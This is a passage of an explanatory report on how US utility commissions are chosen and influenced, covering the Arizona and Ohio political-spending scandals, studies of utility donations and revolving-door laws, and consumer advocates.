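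In August 2026 Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity provider, announced a deal involving an OpenAI data center in Savannah that would need an estimated 3,200 megawatts. *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the company said the deal would take $15 a month off a typical bill but refused to elaborate on its terms, and describes a copy of the contract as heavily redacted. Customers had good reason to care about the deal but little means of judging it. Greater salience gives a commission a motive to examine such a contract, but it does not help voters judge whether the commission has examined it well.

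All five of Georgia's utility commissioners were Republicans until the special elections of November 2025, when two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, unseated incumbents. Georgians were not electing a governor or a president that day, so the vote was about as close as a real election comes to the separate ballot in Besley and Coate's model.

In November 2026 Hubbard kept the seat, and Shelia Edwards, another Democrat, won a seat that a Republican was vacating. Democrats now have three of the five seats, their first majority in more than 20 years. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) connects the result to a backlash over power bills, but the Democratic wins also came amid a national wave for the party.

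Arizona's result is even harder to interpret. Two of the five seats on its commission were up for election (Casanova 2026, *ACC voter guide*), and the race drew unusual attention because of utility costs and data centers (Priest 2026, *Corporation Commission race draws unusual attention over utility costs and data centers*). Democrats won both seats, ending one-party control of the commission (Priest 2026, *Democrats break up all-Republican majority on Corporation Commission*). Republicans keep the other three. But the same election gave Democrats full control of Arizona's state government for the first time in 60 years (Myskow 2026, *Energy and Water Issues Propel Democrats to Victory in Arizona*). Some voters probably chose the Democratic candidates for commissioner because of their electricity bills, and others because they were voting for Democrats in every race.

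*Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports that commissioner elections elsewhere also drew millions of dollars in outside spending and produced some Democratic wins in Republican states. Determining how much utility issues affected the results would require comparing votes for commissioner with votes for other offices. If Democratic candidates for commissioner ran well ahead of Democrats seeking other statewide offices, that would be evidence that people were voting on their utility bills. Similar margins would suggest that people voted mostly by party.

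Georgia is also a problem for the theory because elected commissioners had overseen the bills that angered voters. The bills may have risen for good reasons, but electing commissioners had plainly not been enough to keep customers satisfied.

A Georgia commissioner acknowledged after the election that past decisions would be hard to reverse, especially those on the Vogtle nuclear plant (95.5 WSB, *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills*, 2026). Once a commission has put the cost of a power station into the rate base, customers normally keep paying for it for decades, even if voters later replace the commissioners.

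### When bills become an issue for governors

Besley and Coate's theory explains why elected and appointed commissions should differ when few people vote on utility prices, and implies that the difference should shrink when many do.

In the invented state, a candidate for governor sided with the utility because 100 stakeholders would vote on prices and only 36 customers, or 4%, would. If bills rise and that share grows to 12%, 108 customers would vote on prices. Siding with the utility loses more votes than it gains once the share passes about 11%, so both candidates now promise consumer-friendly commissioners. The appointed commission then ends up as consumer-friendly as an elected one would have been.

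Older evidence suggests that appointed commissioners do feel pressure when prices rise. *Oust the Louse* (Hauge, Jamison and Prieger, 2012) found that higher electricity prices made regulators more likely to be forced out by the person or body they answered to, and that prices seemed to be lower afterwards. Such removals were more likely where regulators were more accountable, so selection rules may still affect how quickly the pressure works.

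Elected commissioners also respond more when the public is paying attention. *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners* (Parinandi and Hitt, 2018) found that Arizona's commission set prices more favorable to consumers when inflation rose and when citizens complained more. This complicates the simple model's prediction, which assumes that elected commissioners always side with customers. If many of them had been winning on party labels, greater attention would make them tougher on utilities too. The gap between elected and appointed commissions could then widen until governors felt enough pressure to follow.

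Testing this will take several years of rate cases. Researchers can compare how allowed returns, relative to what investors require, have changed since 2025 in states with appointed commissions and in states with elected ones. If governors have responded to public anger, returns should fall faster in the states with appointed commissions. Reliability will take longer to judge, because a cut to maintenance budgets this year may not cause a power failure until after the next election.

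## Utility money in Arizona and Ohio

Voters elect Arizona's five utility commissioners, while the governor appoints Ohio's. In the 2010s both states had scandals over secret political spending by a large utility or its parent company. In Arizona the money went into the commission elections, and in Ohio it went to a legislative leader and the man about to become the commission's chair. Research covering many states suggests that utilities gain from political donations, but its most striking figure, a return of more than 800%, is unreliable.

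### The 2014 commission races in Arizona

Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest utility, has more than a million customers. In 2013 it became the first major American utility to win approval for a special fee on homes with rooftop solar panels, which buy less of its electricity. The fee was about $5 a month, though APS had hoped for about $50. In the essay *Buying Power*, Rule (2017), a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that APS therefore had a lot at stake in the 2014 election for two commission seats.

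APS could try to influence the election without voters knowing. After the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, a company could give unlimited sums to 501(c)(4) non-profits, which can campaign for candidates and usually don't have to name their donors.

Spending on the 2014 commission races reached about $4.9 million, including $3.8 million from outside groups. The Arizona Republic reported a widespread belief that APS had supplied about $3.2 million, a press estimate, to groups backing two candidates, Tom Forese and Doug Little. Both candidates won, and neither APS nor its parent company, Pinnacle West, would confirm or deny paying for the campaign.

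In April 2015 APS asked the commission to raise the fee for future solar customers to about $21 a month. That August the commission voted 3–2 to consider the request without waiting for the company's next full rate case. Forese and Little were in the majority.

Two former commissioners then demanded that Forese and Little step aside from the case. They cited *Caperton v. Massey*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision about a coal executive who had spent $3 million to help elect a judge while his company had an appeal headed to that judge's court. The Court held that the judge could not hear the appeal. Arizona's commissioners also act as judges when they decide rate cases, so the same rule arguably applied to them. APS withdrew its request within a week.

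Another commissioner, Bob Burns, asked APS and Pinnacle West to disclose their political spending. APS's chief executive refused in December 2015, saying that forced disclosure would infringe the company's right to free speech. By the following April, Burns was refusing to vote on APS's business until the company complied. Pinnacle West did not acknowledge until 2019 that it had funded political groups in the 2014 elections. By then APS was also spending openly. Floodlight found that APS gave nearly $4.2 million in 2016 to a political committee, which spent almost all of it supporting the company's preferred candidates for the commission.

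Rule describes the commission as apparently captured by early 2015. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In August the commission voted only on when it would consider the fee, and APS never got the increase. Bob Stump, who cast the third vote in the majority, had not been on the 2014 ballot, and an earlier commission had already approved the original fee. A higher fee was also not clearly against the public interest. Solar homes still use the utility's wires, and if they pay less toward them, other customers may have to pay more. A full rate case would have been the natural place to work out how much.

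Parinandi and Hitt's *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners*, which linked Arizona's rate decisions to inflation and complaints, also examined lobbying by the industry and by interest groups, but did not find that it affected the commissioners' rate decisions. Parinandi and Hitt infer that elections reduce the risk of capture, because voters notice prices and commissioners want to be reelected.

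That is evidence that utilities don't simply get whatever they ask for. But a utility that has helped elect sympathetic commissioners may have less need to lobby them, so a study of lobbying could find no effect even if the election spending had worked.

### FirstEnergy's payments in Ohio

Much more is known about Ohio, because prosecutors obtained text messages from executives at FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, and the company admitted the main facts in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms.

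FirstEnergy wanted Ohio to subsidize two struggling nuclear plants owned by its subsidiary FirstEnergy Solutions, which needed the money to keep them open. It also wanted relief from a requirement to file a new rate case in 2024, because it expected the case to reduce its revenue. Executives called this problem "the Ohio hole".

To get the subsidy, FirstEnergy and its subsidiary paid more than $59 million between 2017 and March 2020 to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) group controlled by the politician Larry Householder. The money helped elect Householder's allies to the Ohio House, and they helped make him speaker in January 2019. A FirstEnergy executive had explained in an internal presentation that the company preferred to give through such groups because they did not have to disclose their donors.

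House Bill 6 became law on July 23, 2019. The nuclear plants were to receive an estimated $150 million a year from 2021 to 2027, according to Power Magazine. Legislators repealed that subsidy in 2021, after Householder's arrest. The law also guaranteed FirstEnergy's local utilities a fixed revenue for delivering power, based on 2018, a year of high sales. One executive texted another that they had made a big bet "and it paid off". Opponents tried to put the law to a public vote, and Householder's group spent millions more of the companies' money to stop them.

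The other payment went to Sam Randazzo, general counsel to a group of industrial customers whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. FirstEnergy had been paying Randazzo's own firms since 2010, and it increased the payments in 2015 in exchange for the industrial group dropping its opposition to a settlement before the commission. The payments totaled more than $22 million.

The last $4,333,333 of this arrived around January 2, 2019. It equaled what Randazzo would have received under a consulting arrangement running to 2024, but FirstEnergy admitted it had no legal obligation to pay it then. The Ohio Attorney General alleged in a court filing that the parties had fraudulently structured the payment as a contract buyout. Soon afterwards, Governor Mike DeWine nominated Randazzo to lead the commission, according to the Associated Press' *TAKEAWAYS*, and Randazzo became chair in April.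 Van Orden's *Power Play* (2023) cites press reports that FirstEnergy had spent $1 million backing DeWine's election and that its executives had dined with DeWine to encourage the appointment.

FirstEnergy admitted that it paid the $4.3 million so that Randazzo would advance its interests as commission chair. In July 2019 an executive texted that Randazzo was among those "fighting to the end" to lengthen the nuclear subsidy. That November the commission, under Randazzo's leadership, removed the requirement to file the 2024 rate case.

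Randazzo resigned in November 2020, after FBI agents searched his home and FirstEnergy disclosed the payment, according to TribLive. The company fired six senior executives, including its chief executive. In July 2021 it agreed to pay $230 million. Half went to the US Treasury and half to a program that helps Ohioans pay their utility bills. The company is not allowed to recover any of it from customers.

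A federal judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison in June 2023 and the lobbyist Matt Borges to five, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*. In August 2024 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $20 million to settle with the state. Randazzo had pleaded not guilty to federal charges and died in April 2024, before trial, so the case against him rests on the company's admissions.

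This was corruption and not capture by Hempling's definition, but it is about as strong a case of capture as one could expect to find by Carpenter and Moss's test. The company acted deliberately, and the commission then canceled a proceeding that the company expected to cost it money. Even so, nobody can be sure how the commission would have voted under another chair.

E&E News' *FirstEnergy says it paid millions for political favors* compares FirstEnergy's agreement in the Ohio case with one that Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, reached in 2020 over a bribery charge tied to its lobbying in Illinois.

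### When donations became legal in 30 states

Scandals show what some utilities have done, but not how much political money usually affects a commission. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar utilities that differ in whether they are allowed to donate. Van Orden, then at the University of California, Irvine, used the repeal of the 1935 Public Utility Holding Company Act (PUHCA) to make such a comparison.

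PUHCA regulated companies that owned utilities in scattered parts of the country. A little-noticed provision barred these companies and their subsidiaries from giving corporate money to candidates or parties, even in state elections. They could still run political action committees, which pool donations from employees and shareholders. After Congress repealed the law in 2005, state law determined whether the companies could donate. Thirty of the 50 states allowed corporate donations.

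The companies had lobbied for repeal mainly so they could merge more freely. Official reports on the consequences did not cover donations, and most of the state rules were decades old. States therefore probably did not choose their rules in anticipation of the repeal.

Van Orden compared the returns on equity that commissions allowed from 2000 to 2015 using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the 20 states where donations remained banned from the change in the 30 where they had become legal. For example, if the average return fell by 0.6 percentage points in the 30 states and by 1 point in the 20, the estimated effect would be an increase of 0.4 points.

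Van Orden found that after the repeal, commissions in the 30 states allowed returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. For an average utility with $2 billion invested, half of it from shareholders, the increase is worth about $4 million a year. Donations by these utilities more than doubled, rising by about $46,000 a year in each state.

The timing of donations also suggests that utilities wanted something in exchange. In the 30 states, the increase in donations to candidates was more than twice as large in years when the commission set a new return, though the difference is only marginally significant. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, which covers donations from 1999 to 2010, found that utilities gave more to state politicians when they faced more opposition in commission hearings. The increase was larger when the regulators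 were closer to reappointment, which is when politicians have the most power over them.

### How well the comparison holds up

Before the repeal, commissions allowed similar average returns in the two groups of states, 10.85% in the 30 and 10.77% in the 20, and the averages had moved in much the same way. Mergers do not seem to explain the later gap, since it remained when Van Orden compared utilities with the same parent company.

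The estimate is still imprecise. It is based on 246 commission decisions, and some versions are statistically significant at the 5% level but others only at the 10% level.

A more serious problem is that utilities exempt from PUHCA also donated more in the 30 states after 2005. These utilities, which included APS's parent company, were exempt mostly because they operated in one state or region. They had always been free to donate wherever state law allowed it, so the repeal should not have affected them. They may have been keeping up with other utilities, but something else may have been changing in those states that encouraged donations and could have raised returns too.

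The evidence from exempt utilities' returns is inconclusive. In the 2023 paper, exempt utilities in the 30 states did not get systematically higher returns after the repeal, which supports the main result. But in an earlier draft, *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence*, Van Orden (2022) found that their returns in those states were already rising relative to the other 20 before the repeal. That made the exempt utilities a poor check on the main result, and the draft did not pursue the comparison.

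The size of the donations also gives reason to doubt that they raised returns. Some of the 30 states capped corporate donations and others did not. If donations buy higher returns, the effect should be larger where utilities could give more. Donations rose by about $65,000 a year in the states without limits and by only $17,000 in the states with caps, but returns rose by similar amounts, 0.45 and 0.36 points. The figure for the capped states is too uncertain to rule out a real difference. Still, the comparison was a good test of whether more money bought more influence, and it did not show that it did.

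Evidence from other industries is mixed. Van Orden cites studies that linked donations to favorable decisions in telecommunications and health care, but also a 2021 study by Fouirnaies and Fowler that found no benefit to insurance companies when states relaxed their donation rules. Repealing PUHCA probably helped utilities somewhat, but a single study with these weaknesses cannot establish how much.

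### The 800% return

The claim that utilities earned more than 800% on their donations comes from Van Orden's 2022 draft, which put the rise in returns at 0.45 points and the rise in donations to political parties at about $170,000 a year. Utilities filed a rate case about every three years, so the calculation was:

Extra profit = $2 billion × 50% × 0.45% = $4.5 million

Extra donations = $170,000 × 3 years ≈ $500,000

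The utility gets back $9 for each dollar it gives, a gain of $8, or 800%.

The calculation compares one year of extra profit with three years of donations. Counting three years of both would give $27 of extra profit for each extra dollar donated, a return of 2,600%. The 2023 revision lowered the estimate of extra donations to $46,000 a year and left out the percentage return. Each extra dollar would have brought in about $87 on the revised figures, a return of roughly 8,600%.

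A figure that can change this much is not a useful measure of what donations earn. It is also hard to believe that utilities could make such returns on donations and still give only about $61,000 a year in each state, the average per company in the 2023 study. Either the estimated effect on returns is too high, or the donations worked alongside other kinds of influence, such as lobbying and undisclosed spending, whose cost is not included in the calculation.

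Such data can miss both the payments and the rewards in a case like Ohio's. Generation Now, which received nearly a thousand times that average annual donation, was neither a candidate nor a party. One of the company's main rewards was the cancellation of a rate case. Van Orden's data measure a commission's generosity only when it sets a new return, so they would not include a commission that helps a utility by leaving its rates alone.

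### Donations to elected commissioners

Where voters elect utility commissioners, donors can support them directly. Floodlight, a news organization that investigates energy companies, counted donations of $250 or more to the 54 commissioners elected in nine states over the ten years to the end of 2023. About $13.5 million, or 35% of the total, came from utilities, fossil-fuel companies and people or groups connected with them. Renewable energy interests gave $5.1 million. The utility and fossil-fuel share was highest in Alabama, at almost 55%.

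Van Orden, by contrast, found that utilities gave commissioners only $102,274 in 16 years, all of it in Louisiana and Oklahoma. The gap is so large mainly because Van Orden counted donations from the utilities themselves, while Floodlight also included fossil-fuel companies, utility executives, lawyers who appear before the commission, contractors and allied political committees. Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi forbid regulated utilities from giving to commissioners, but in all three states Floodlight found money reaching commissioners through people and groups close to the utilities.

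Floodlight's broader count gives a better idea of how much money is involved in these elections, but its donors don't all want what utilities want. A gas producer may care more about drilling permits than about a utility's return on equity. Donations also don't guarantee votes. Bob Anthony, an Oklahoma commissioner, received 65% of his donations from utility and fossil-fuel sources, yet he was often the only commissioner to vote against policies that he thought made customers pay for utilities' mistakes.

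### Who receives the money

How commissioners are chosen affects whom a utility has reason to pay. Arizona elects its commissioners, so the money went into campaign groups to influence voters. In Ohio the governor appoints them, so a utility that wanted a friendly chair had to influence the governor's choice or win over the person chosen, and FirstEnergy appears to have tried both. It also needed the legislature, because only a new law could subsidize the nuclear plants, and this would have been true even if the commission had been elected.

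Van Orden's results fit this pattern. Most of the donations in the data went to politicians who oversee the commission, and these should matter less where voters, not politicians, choose the commissioners. When Van Orden left out states with elected commissioners, the estimated effect on returns rose from 0.42 to 0.52 points. Those states had too few decisions to study separately. Elected commissioners may well face less pressure from politicians, but they need campaign money of their own. So the result is compatible with Besley and Coate's finding that household prices are lower under elected commissions, but it doesn't show that those commissions are harder to influence.

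New Mexico's largest electric utility spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on commission elections before the state switched to appointed commissioners in 2023. The new commission gave the utility about a quarter of the rate increase it requested and ordered it to return about $115 million to customers. Even so, Mariel Nanasi, who runs a renewable energy group there, told Floodlight that she preferred the elected commission. Campaign records had let opponents see the utility's spending and use it against the candidates the utility supported.

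A commission's decisions are worth as much to a utility whether its members are elected, as in Arizona, or appointed, as in Ohio, so the motive to influence them remains. Disclosure rules can work under either system, and secrecy mattered in both scandals. As part of its agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy had to state publicly that its effort "would not have been possible" on that scale without a 501(c)(4) group. In Arizona, opponents asked the two commissioners to stand aside but could not prove who had paid for the 2014 campaign. Disclosure does not stop companies from giving, however. APS openly spent more in 2016 than the press thought it had secretly spent in 2014.

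## Commissioners' careers and revolving-door laws

Besides campaign money, a utility can offer a commissioner a well-paid job once they leave office. Most states have revolving-door laws that restrict such moves, often only mildly. Research suggests that these laws affect who serves on a commission, and for how long, more clearly than they affect its decisions.

### Careers before and after the commission

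Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future?*, listed the 818 commissioners who served in the 50 states between 2000 and 2020 and found the earlier careers of 805. About 42% had worked in utility regulation, 33% had held elected office, 30% came from the governor's staff or circle, and a quarter had worked in or close to the industries that commissions regulate. Many commissioners fit more than one of these categories. Appointed commissioners were twice as likely as elected ones to have an industry background (28% versus 14%) and were also more likely to have worked in utility regulation (45% versus 26%).

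The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, found that 13% of the 199 commissioners in office in 2004 had held jobs in regulated industries. This is lower than Heern's figure, probably because Heern also counts work adjacent to those industries. The Center found only eight commissioners with a background as consumer advocates. One of them, the new head of the Illinois commission, lost the post in 2005 when the state senate fell two votes short of confirming the appointment. A senator had complained of "a certain bias against utility companies".

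Heern could find out what 473 of the 818 commissioners did after leaving office. Half of those 473 went to work in or adjacent to the industries they had regulated. Many set up consulting or government-relations firms, and others became senior company lawyers, executives or board members. The share was 51% for appointed commissioners and 42% for elected ones, many of whom went on to other political offices.

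Half is probably too high an estimate for all commissioners, because many of those Heern could not trace had retired. If none of the untraced commissioners took industry work, the share would be 29%, which is still large. But the figure doesn't show whether the prospect of a job affected any decision. Earlier ties to industry can matter too, as they did for Ohio's Sam Randazzo, whom FirstEnergy had paid for years before his appointment.

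### Why a future job might make a regulator lenient or strict

The usual worry is that regulators will be lenient towards a company that offers them a later job. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (Brezis and Weiss, 1997) models a company that offers a regulator a higher wage than the regulator could earn elsewhere. The company gains if lax regulation adds more to its profit than the extra wages cost. For the invented utility, an extra percentage point of return was worth $50 million a year. Paying a former commissioner $200,000 a year above the going rate would cost it an extra $2 million over ten years.

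De Chiara and Schwarz argue that when a company hires former regulators, those still in office can see that it rewards leniency, so nobody has to propose trading leniency for a job.

Other economists think the prospect of an industry job can improve regulation. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two main reasons. Regulators who hope to work in the industry have a reason to learn it well, which also helps them regulate it. They may also be tougher, to show future employers how capable they are. Che also finds that some collusion could help the public, because regulators might investigate a company harder in the hope of finding something worth a secret deal. Some of these deals fail, and the public then benefits from the investigation.

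*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) examines how the revolving door affects investment by utilities. Utilities build plants that last for decades, but their managers and regulators stay in their posts for only a few years. If both leave at the same time, neither has much reason to keep a long-term bargain, so the utility has little incentive to invest. Salant finds that staggered terms and a revolving door can lead to better results when each side responds to how the other has behaved. A commissioner who may want a job in the industry has a reason to keep promises to investors.

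These theories predict different effects from a revolving-door law. If the prospect of industry jobs makes commissioners lenient, restricting those jobs should lower prices. If Che is right, the same restriction could make regulators less knowledgeable or less tough. Salant's account suggests that it could discourage investment, though the drop in investment might not affect prices for years.

### Evidence from federal regulators

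William Gormley in 1979 and Jeffrey Cohen in 1986 published early tests using votes on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone companies. Law and Long cite both among the evidence that the revolving door influences regulators, while *Oust the Louse* describes the research as mixed. According to Heern's review of the wider literature, regulators who come from an industry tend to favor it, most strongly in their last year in office if they hope to move to the private sector.

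Voting records have the same weakness as Carpenter and Moss's example of the telecommunications commissioner, because companies may hire people who already agreed with them.

Research described in ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) avoids part of this problem by looking at what officials did before they left. It uses the employment records of 22 million federal employees over two decades. Federal law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on its business for a year after they leave, but only if their salary exceeded a threshold. An unusually large number of employees earned just under the threshold, possibly because they held their pay down to avoid the restriction. Regulators in this group brought fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules.

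This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of outside work is associated with leniency. It is not conclusive, because officials who turn down a raise to avoid the restriction may differ from their colleagues in other ways. It also shows that some officials arrange their careers to avoid the restrictions in a revolving-door law.

### Electricity prices after the laws

States passed revolving-door laws in different years, so Law and Long could estimate the laws' effect on electricity prices by difference-in-differences, the method Van Orden used for donations. Their data cover 1960 to 1996. They controlled for fuel costs, income, population, politics, whether voters elected the commission, and each state's own trend.

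The comparison is reasonable because the laws covered state employees generally and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably did not pass them in response to electricity prices. Law and Long also tested whether prices, costs, population, income or politics predicted when a state would adopt a law, and none did significantly.

When they estimated a single average effect for all the years after adoption, they found no significant change in residential, commercial or industrial prices. They then estimated each year separately, in case the effect changed over time. Residential and commercial prices still showed no significant effect after adoption, but industrial prices did:

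| Time relative to the law | Industrial prices | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years to 1 year before | 3–4% lower | Not significant |
| Year of adoption | 4% lower | Not significant |
| 1 year after | 5% lower | 10% level only |
| 2 years after | 7% lower | 5% level |
| 3 years after | 6% lower | 10% level only |
| 4 years after | 9% lower | 1% level |
| 5 years after | 4% lower | Not significant |
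| 6 or more years after | 5% lower | Not significant |

Law and Long conclude that revolving-door laws lowered prices for industrial customers for about four years and then had no further effect. They suggest that factories gained because they are organized enough to take advantage when utilities lose influence, and because the laws do not stop them from hiring former commissioners. The effect may have faded because commissions must eventually let utilities recover higher costs, or because utilities turned to lobbying and campaign donations instead.

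The evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. The percentages compare prices with those more than five years before the law, and industrial prices were already about 4% below that baseline in the year before it passed. Over the next four years, they were only about 1, 3, 2 and 5 percentage points lower than in that year. The estimate for the sixth year onward is also as large as the one for the first year, but less precise. The data therefore do not show that the effect disappeared, since it may have lasted or may never have existed.

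Chance could also explain some of the results. Law and Long made 36 yearly estimates, 12 for each type of price, and four are significant at the 5% level. About two would be expected by chance alone. Two of the four are for residential prices three and five years before the laws existed, and Law and Long regard these results as an anomaly.

The single average has a different problem, one shared by many studies of laws that start in different years. It is partly based on comparing states that have just passed a law with states that passed one earlier. Suppose one state's law cuts prices by 8% in 1975 and the effect gradually wears off by 1990, while a second state's 1985 law does nothing. As prices in the first state rise again, prices in the second fall relative to them, so the method wrongly estimates that the second law cut prices. Estimating each year separately helps but does not fully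 solve the problem if the laws had different effects in different states.

Most of the laws were also fairly weak. Law and Long collected separate data on commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. About two-thirds had been subject to some restriction, but only 11% had been banned from working for regulated utilities. The price results are therefore weak evidence of what a strict ban would do.

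### Shorter careers under the laws

Law and Long's data on commissioners give clearer results. They traced the later careers of 97 of the 129 who left in those years. Some states forbid former commissioners to work on cases they handled in office. Commissioners under this rule served about three years less than others (the average was 6.6 years) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to work in the private sector afterwards.

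The sample is small, and the comparison is between different states rather than within the same states before and after a law. It also doesn't account for whether commissioners were elected, which could matter because elected commissioners are less likely to move into industry. The exact figures are therefore uncertain. A fuller study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), again found that commissioners under these laws served for less time and that fewer took private-sector jobs. It also found that they had less expertise.

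*Oust the Louse*, by Janice Hauge, Mark Jamison and James Prieger, found something similar in records of 1,164 commissioners from 1970 to 2005. About 22% left before their terms ended, and commissioners left early at a 39% higher rate in states that restricted later industry jobs. To check whether officials in those states simply had higher turnover, the economists also looked at 609 regents of public universities, who have no private industry to join. The restrictions had no significant effect on how long the regents stayed.

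Hauge and colleagues take the higher departure rate as a sign that most commissioners were not leaving for industry jobs, since the restrictions should have made those jobs less attractive. But Law and Long point out that a restriction can also make a commissioner want to leave sooner. Under a ban on working on former cases, every new case adds to the work a commissioner can't do after leaving, so someone who plans a career in the industry has a reason to leave early.

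The records do not show why anyone left. The results for mid-term departures are also no longer statistically significant when each state is compared only with itself, partly because about half of the states never changed their restrictions during the period. Still, two sets of records link the laws to shorter service. The evidence on prices is less consistent. Law and Long found a significant price drop only for industrial customers, and only for a few years. Hauge and colleagues found lower electricity prices under the restrictions, but their model was mainly meant to test whether forcing commissioners out lowers later prices.

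### Losing office after a price rise

Besides any interest in an industry job, commissioners have an interest in staying in office, which Hauge and colleagues found they risk losing when electricity prices are high. In 2006, for example, after a decision that greatly increased household prices, Maryland's legislature tried to remove every member of the state's commission by dissolving it.

The average effect was much smaller. A 10% higher residential price was associated with a mid-term departure rate about 7% higher. Industrial prices had a larger effect, probably because a few big customers can pressure a governor more easily than millions of households.

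In *Regulating in the Public Interest*, a paper for the national association of utility commissioners, Zheng, Keogh and Zitelman (2017) looked for the same pattern between 2000 and 2015. They found no significant correlation between large rate increases and how long commissioners served or how many left. They looked at only the largest shareholder-owned utility in each state, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their interviews with staff at six commissions that had been through a crisis suggest that customers' anger at the utility may predict turnover better than the size of a rate increase.

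If commissioners do lose their jobs because of high prices, they have a reason to resist a utility even if they would like to work for it later. The strength of that reason depends on whether they care more about staying in office or about their later careers.

### What an experienced commissioner is worth

Shorter service could make a commission less able to challenge a utility. A commission must support its decisions with evidence, and an experienced commissioner is more likely to know where to look for it. *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) tested this using 947 rate increases and 218 rate decreases between 1980 and 2000. In an average year, a utility had a 24% chance of an increase and a 5% chance of a decrease. When the commissioners' average time in office was 2.8 years longer, the chance of an increase fell by 2.3 percentage points and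 the chance of a decrease rose by 1.9 points.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since commissioners who keep prices down may last longer in office. But if experience does help, a revolving-door law could leave the commission less able to find a utility's mistakes, even as it removes one reason for leniency. The two effects might roughly cancel out in the prices that Law and Long studied.

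Florida gave up some expertise to put more distance between its commission and the utilities. After scandals in the late 2000s over contacts between the two, the governor forced several commissioners to resign and appointed a newspaper editor and a county accountant. Heern found that about 75% of the state's commissioners before then had experience in utility regulation, compared with 40% of those appointed since. The same trade-off matters for AI testing bodies, because people move between them and AI companies.

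De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, identify two other drawbacks of a complete ban on industry jobs. Industry loses the know-how of former regulators, and the government may have to pay more to recruit regulators who cannot expect a lucrative second career. They favor a limit that depends on what the regulator reported about the company. A commission might, for example, let a member join a utility after ruling against it but not after ruling in its favor. This would remove the reward for leniency without banning all industry jobs. The rule would be hard to apply to a commissioner who had decided dozens of issues in a single rate case, some for the utility and some against.

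### Longer terms and the fear of criticism

A commissioner might also favor a utility to avoid trouble. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, considers a commission deciding whether to open a review that could cut a utility's prices. The utility knows its own costs, but the commissioners have to estimate them. The utility will complain loudly if they open a review by mistake, but will say nothing if they wrongly leave prices alone. Less able commissioners who worry about their reputations will therefore leave prices alone too often, even if they want to serve the public and nobody has offered them anything.

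Leaver expects this worry to be greatest when terms are short, because commissioners will soon need to impress another employer. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews when a utility's costs fall. Under the version of capture theory that Leaver tests, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because they give a company and a commissioner more time to build a corrupt relationship.

Data from 99 utilities in 39 states between 1982 and 1990 fit Leaver's theory better. Lengthening terms from five to six years raised the yearly chance of a review by about 12 percentage points for the utilities whose costs had fallen most, but made no difference for those whose costs had risen most. Residential prices were also lower where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year.

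Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household per year, but this assumes each household used almost 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The average American household at the time used around 9,000, which makes the saving about $6.

Leaver rejects capture on the basis of the data. The data are evidence against the idea that long terms make commissioners easier to corrupt, but not against the idea that the prospect of industry jobs makes them lenient. The economist George Hilton, who coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972, thought that commissioners who did not expect reappointment kept companies happy because they hoped to work for them. Short terms would make this problem worse too. Leaver set it aside on the grounds that legislation had largely stopped commissioners from moving to industry jobs, but Heern's figures show that they still do.

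Experience could explain the results too, because commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job. Leaver tried to allow for this but had only a rough measure of experience. The records also did not consistently show whether the commission or the utility had asked for a review.

All three explanations support longer terms, although Leaver does not go as far as recommending lifetime appointments. If commissioners' fear of criticism is part of the problem, it also matters who criticizes them. Leaver suggests independent audits and public funding for customers' groups, so that commissioners also face criticism for mistakes that favor the utility.

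## Consumer advocates and funded intervenors

The customers' groups that Leaver wants to fund can criticize commissioners and also supply evidence that a commission would otherwise lack. To fund opposition to utilities, most states have a permanent consumer advocate, and a smaller number pay the costs of private intervenors. Commissions appear to allow utilities somewhat lower returns where there is an advocate. It is much less certain whether paying private groups has a similar effect.

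### Why a second expert matters

A court can overturn a commission's decision if the evidence in the case doesn't support it. Commissioners who suspect that a utility's request is too high therefore need someone to show why.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a 2006 case in which Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents Illinois customers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and recommended a substantially lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commission commented on the value of the board's approach and allowed 10.045%. The expert's testimony gave the commission a documented reason to go below its staff's figure, although nobody knows what it would have allowed without the expert.

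Utilities typically recover the cost of their lawyers and experts from customers, according to *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation* (2021), a survey for the national association of utility commissioners (NARUC). Customers therefore pay for the utility's case even when no one presents theirs.

New evidence helps only if the regulator has to respond to it. Fremeth and colleagues point out that Britain has set up consumer advocates on the American model, but its regulators have a much weaker duty to explain their decisions. This makes it easier for them to ignore a good argument.

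### Public advocates and paid intervenors

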